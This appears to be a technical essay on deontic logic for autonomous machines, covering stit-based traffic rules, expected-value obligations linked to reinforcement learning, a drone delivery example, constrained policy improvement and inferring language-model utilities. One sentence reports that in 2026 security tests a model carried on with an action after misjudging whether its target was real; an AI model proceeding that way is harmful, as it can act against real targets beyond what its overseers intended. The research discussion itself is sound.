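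Even a simple rule can have more than one translation. "Do not hit someone from behind" could mean that the car ought to ensure that no such collision happens, a duty that lapses once a collision is inevitable. It could also mean that the car ought not to *deliberately* bring one about. This duty still holds when the collision is inevitable, but the car then meets it trivially.

The right-of-way rule caused more trouble. Under the first translation, a car ought to ensure that it does not proceed unless everyone else has given way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop, it can satisfy this rule only if everyone else gives way, so the logic implies that it ought to make them do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas called this unreasonable and revised the rule. Under their new version, a car ought to ensure that if it has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed. But this is equivalent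 to "either the car has right of way or it does not proceed", so by the same inference, a car that can't stop still ought to ensure that it has right of way.

Their main criticism concerns accidents between other cars. Under the Mobileye proposal, a self-driving car is responsible only for avoiding accidents that it might itself be part of. Yet a car that brakes repeatedly can make the car behind it brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. The argument that the rules allow this has four steps:

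1. A car deliberately brings about an accident if its act guarantees the accident and the accident was not already inevitable.
2. A car refrains from bringing it about if it deliberately ensures that it does not do so.
3. The rules allow a car to refrain from refraining.
4. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to deliberately bringing the accident about, so the rules allow that too.

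The equivalence in the last step follows from what it means to refrain. A car can refrain from causing an accident only if it has some act that would guarantee the accident and chooses a different one. So if it has such an act and deliberately doesn't refrain, it must be choosing an act that guarantees the accident.

The third step is questionable because it turns a limit on responsibility into a permission. A defender of the rules could reply that accidents between other cars are a matter for other laws. The argument also covers only acts that guarantee an accident, and repeated braking usually just makes one more likely. Expected value handles this ordinary case better. If braking raises the probability of a crash worth −1,000 points by half a percentage point, it lowers expected value by 5 points, and the car should brake only if doing so gains more than that. Any impartial consequentialist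 would count this loss, whether or not the car was in the crash.

### Obligations from expected value

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) replaced dominance with expected value and called the result Expected Act Utilitarianism. The values can come from any source, so the name does not imply a commitment to utilitarianism as a moral theory. Obligations in the new logic can include probabilities, so a car that cannot rule out a collision can still be obliged to keep the risk below one in a thousand.

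The logic gives each act *K* a quality, *Q(K)*. If no further choices matter, the quality is the probability-weighted average value of the histories that *K* allows. Otherwise it is

*Q(K)* = Σ *Pr(m′ | m)* × max *Q(K′)*, summed over the next moments *m′*.

Here *m* is the present moment, *Pr(m′ | m)* is the probability that *K* leads to *m′*, and the maximum covers the acts *K′* available at *m′*. Like the Bellman equation, the formula assumes that the agent will choose well later. An act is optimal if no other available act has a higher quality.

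A small tree in the paper shows how this works. The agent first chooses *K*1 or *K*2. If it chooses *K*1, it then chooses between *K*3 and *K*4. *B* stands for a condition that the agent might have a duty to bring about.

| Plan | Possible values | Average | Does *B* hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K*1, then *K*3 | 7 for certain | 7.0 | No |
| *K*1, then *K*4 | 8 (probability 0.7) or 4 (probability 0.3) | 6.8 | Yes |
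| *K*2 | 10 or 5 (probability 0.5 each) | 7.5 | Yes |

After *K*1, the agent's best choice is *K*3, so the quality of *K*1 is 7.0. The quality of *K*2 is 7.5, so it is the only optimal act. Since *B* holds however *K*2 turns out, the agent ought to ensure *B*. If it wrongly chooses *K*1, its best remaining act is *K*3, and it no longer has a duty to ensure *B*.

Dominance gives a different result on the same tree. The histories under *K*1 have values from 4 to 8 and those under *K*2 have values from 5 to 10. The ranges overlap, so neither act dominates the other and both are optimal. *B* fails in one of the histories under *K*1, so under this rule the agent has no duty to ensure *B*. It makes no difference if the agent is certain to choose *K*3 after *K*1, because 7 still lies between 5 and 10. Stochastic dominance does not exclude any of the three plans either, because the first has the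 best chance of reaching 7, the second has the best chance of reaching 8, and only the third can reach 10.

The duty that expected value supports here depends on the probabilities, but the dominance verdict does not. If *p* is the probability that *K*2 yields 10, the quality of *K*2 is 5 + 5*p*, which is higher than 7 only when *p* is above 0.4. A designer who estimated *p* at 0.5 when it was really 0.35 would derive a duty that does not exist.

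### Why the optimal acts match

Suppose the value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The quality of an act then becomes

*Q(K)* = Σ *Pr(m′ | m)* × [ *R(m′)* + γ × max *Q(K′)* ],

where *R(m′)* is the reward for reaching *m′* and γ is the discount factor. This is the quantity that an agent maximises at each step under the Bellman equation, so the act that is optimal in the logic is also the act that is optimal in reinforcement learning.

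The logic assigns values to whole histories, including the past, while the Bellman equation counts only future rewards. This difference does not affect the ranking of acts. Suppose the agent has collected 5 points in its first two steps, γ is 0.9, and two acts now offer future rewards worth 10 and 8. The whole histories are then worth 5 + 0.9² × 10 = 13.1 and 5 + 0.9² × 8 = 11.48. The past adds the same amount to both, and the discount for elapsed time reduces both future rewards in the same proportion.

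The match lets the program find optimal acts with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The program then uses PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, to test whether each optimal act ensures the property. But it examines the best behaviour for a given reward, which a trained machine may only approximate, like the mouse that runs to the corner of the maze. The machine may then fail to meet obligations that the checker identifies.

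The probabilities also come from the model of the environment, whereas *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* takes them from the agent's beliefs. A machine that believed *p* was 0.35 when it was 0.5 in the designer's model would therefore have different obligations in the two logics.

### A drone, a hospital and a playground

An obligation that concerns only the agent's next act can guarantee very little about the future. Suppose a drone must reach a hospital immediately to its east and avoid a playground immediately to its south, with walls to the north and west. Each move goes in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time and in each of the other three directions 10 per cent of the time. If the drone hits a wall, it stays where it is and tries again. The flight ends when it reaches the hospital or the playground.

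When the drone flies east, it reaches the hospital with a probability of 0.7, reaches the playground with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise stays put. If it keeps flying east, it eventually reaches the hospital with a probability of

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875.

Suppose the designer asks whether the drone ought to ensure at least a 0.8 chance of reaching the hospital. Flying east is the best first move, but it does not ensure this by itself. If the drone stayed put and then kept flying south, it would have only a 0.125 chance of reaching the hospital from there. The first move therefore guarantees a chance of only 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.725.

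A *strategic* obligation covers the agent's whole plan. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain that an agent has such an obligation if the required property holds when it follows its optimal policy throughout. The drone's best policy is always to fly east, so it has a strategic obligation to reach the hospital with a probability of at least 80 per cent. It has no such obligation at 90 per cent, because no available policy is that reliable.

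The dominance checker would not rule out any direction for the same drone, even straight at the playground. Every first move might lead to the hospital or the playground, so all four have the same best and worst values. If the hospital is worth 100 and the playground −100, a policy of flying east has an expected value of 75 and a policy of flying south −75.

The strategic obligation still depends on the reward. Suppose the drone can also take a detour that reaches the hospital 98 per cent of the time, but the delay costs 20 points. If landing on the playground is worth −*c*, the expected values are

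direct route: 0.875 × 100 − 0.125*c* = 87.5 − 0.125*c*

detour: 0.98 × 100 − 0.02*c* − 20 = 78 − 0.02*c*.

The direct route is better if *c* is below about 90. A designer who set *c* at 50 would therefore build a drone that takes the direct route and is not obliged to ensure a 95 per cent chance of reaching the hospital. With the checker, she could discover this before the first flight.

### Searching for unexpected obligations

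Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a designer who checks that her nursing robot ought to help patients. She would be surprised to learn that it also ought sometimes to speed away afterwards, and would discover this only if she thought to check for it. A program could list every obligation up to a certain length, but even short formulas can produce more than 100,000 of them, and most are trivial. For example, one that the researchers generated at random limited the probability that an agent would stay in a certain square until it reached another, but the first square was a wall, so the agent could never enter it.

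They therefore wrote a search that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. In a pilot study, four graduate students in computer science examined an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. Each student scored 10 random obligations on a scale from 0 to 100, then scored one new obligation in each of 20 rounds while the program learned their preferences. Finally, each student scored 10 obligations the program had selected, mixed with 10 random ones.

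The selected obligations scored 66 on average and the random ones 13. Of the 20 obligations that made up the four students' top fives, the program had selected 19. This is good evidence that the search beats random sampling for these four people, but weaker evidence that it would reveal ethical problems, because the grid had no ethical content, as the researchers acknowledge. They also observed that the program sometimes concentrated on one feature a student liked and ignored others. That is a serious drawback in a tool for finding surprises, since the designer may give low scores to subjects she has not thought about.

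### Adding an obligation to a mission

Once a designer knows that her drone takes the riskier route, she could raise *c* until the drone takes the detour. Makarova and Abbas suggest instead keeping the reward for the mission and stating the obligation separately. In their example, a home-care robot earns more reward for finishing its tasks quickly, but the fastest order may conflict with household customs, such as having breakfast after a shower, or taking medicine after breakfast except on fasting days. Writing a single reward that correctly balances speed and all these customs is hard, and stating the customs as rules is easier.

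The algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy that satisfies the obligation. It starts with a policy that satisfies it, even if the reward is poor, and then goes through the situations one at a time. In each, it removes the actions that would make the probability of success too low, and switches to the most rewarding remaining action if that is an improvement. It stops when no single change helps.

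They prove that this process ends at a policy that meets the obligation and that no permitted change in a single situation would improve. A better policy may still exist if reaching it requires several changes at once, so the algorithm can sometimes pick a permitted action at random to help find it. In a test with a robot on a six-square grid, the robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 85 per cent. Without random choices, the algorithm did not find the best policy. With them, it found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at the best setting. The problems were small enough that the researchers could also find the best policy by trying every one, so the results give little evidence of how the method would work in a realistic machine.

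The algorithm's test is also stricter than the obligation. The obligation concerns the probability of success from the start, but the algorithm applies the same threshold in every situation from which success is possible. Suppose the robot is equally likely to enter either of two rooms. In the first it is certain to succeed, and in the second it can choose between a rewarding action with an 80 per cent chance of success and a less rewarding one with a 90 per cent chance. Choosing the rewarding action gives it a 90 per cent chance overall, which satisfies the obligation, but the algorithm removes that action because 80 per cent is below the threshold of 85.

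With a required probability of 95 per cent, the drone takes the detour whatever value the designer gives *c*. This protects people from a mistake in the reward, but it departs from the expected-value rule. Suppose a third route is as quick as the direct one and succeeds 94.9 per cent of the time. With *c* at 50, its expected value is about 92 and that of the detour is 77. The obligation excludes the third route, and would still exclude it if the patient needed the delivery urgently. Makarova and Abbas note that thresholds like this can look arbitrary, though engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components. An expected-value theorist could accept the threshold as a decision procedure for a designer who distrusts her estimate of *c*, but not as a standard of right action.

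Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, which Kolker and colleagues programmed in 2023, also favours the detour without requiring a fixed threshold. If the drone lands on the playground after taking the direct route, the shorter flight has to justify a risk more than six times that of the detour. If it lands there after taking the detour, the choice can at least be defended as the safer one.

But an expected-value theorist can also defend the direct route by saying that it had the better average on the designer's figures. That defence succeeds if the figures describe the harm correctly, and rejecting it would then give safety more weight than the outcomes justify. If the figures are wrong, retrospection may expose the mistake, because people often find it easier to recognise a bad excuse than to assign a number to the harm of injuring a child, but someone still has to tell the machine which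 excuses are bad.

### Language models

Researchers have to infer a language model's preferences from its answers, much as economists infer people's preferences from what they buy, because the model does not come with a readable table of acts, states and values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and calculated the utilities that best fitted the choices. They also asked about lotteries, and found that in larger models the utility of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes.

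This suggests that larger models fit expected utility theory better. But a model can fit that theory and still violate the expected-value rule, as the cautious agent does by maximising the expected square root of value.

A close fit does not guarantee that a model respects dominance either. Suppose a cure has a utility of 100 and death 0, and the model's valuations of drugs are wrong by 3 points. It might value a drug with a 52 per cent chance of a cure at 49 and one with a 50 per cent chance at 53. It would choose the second drug, although the first stochastically dominates it. An average error of 3 points would look small in a report on expected utility. To test for dominance, a researcher should offer the model many pairs of drugs in which one dominates the other, and count how often it chooses the worse one.

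The way a question is presented can also produce misleading utilities. If a model always picked the first option, and a researcher asked every question in both orders, each option would win half the time. The calculated utilities would make the model look indifferent between all the options, even though it had not compared them. The researcher can detect this by looking at the answers for each order separately. She can also split a column of the table into two identical columns, as with the hot and cold suppers, and see whether the model's answer changes.

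Questions about lotteries also give the model the possible states and their probabilities, which a model working on its own has to supply itself. In the 2026 security tests, Claude Mythos 5 carried on because it misjudged the probability that its target was real. A questionnaire that stated this probability would not have revealed the mistake. Good answers about stated risks are therefore only partial evidence of how a model will act.

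Some people expect advanced AI to fit expected utility theory, even if today's models don't, because others can exploit an agent that doesn't fit it. Suppose a model has drug C and would give up a point to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. Someone who offers these exchanges in turn collects three points, and the model ends up with C again. If it had refused every exchange, it would have had three more points in every state. On this argument, advanced systems that avoid such losses will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

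*Will AI avoid exploitation?* concludes that this argument fails, though its failure is informative about how to model advanced systems. The argument has a gap because the model could avoid the loss without changing its preferences. It could foresee the third exchange and refuse the first, or it could keep a record and refuse to take back anything it had given up. Either way, its preferences would still run in a circle, so no utility function would fit them. The second policy needs a memory of earlier exchanges, which a model may lack if each offer comes in a separate conversation. Its makers can test for this weakness by offering it a series of exchanges and checking whether it ends up with less than if it had refused them all.
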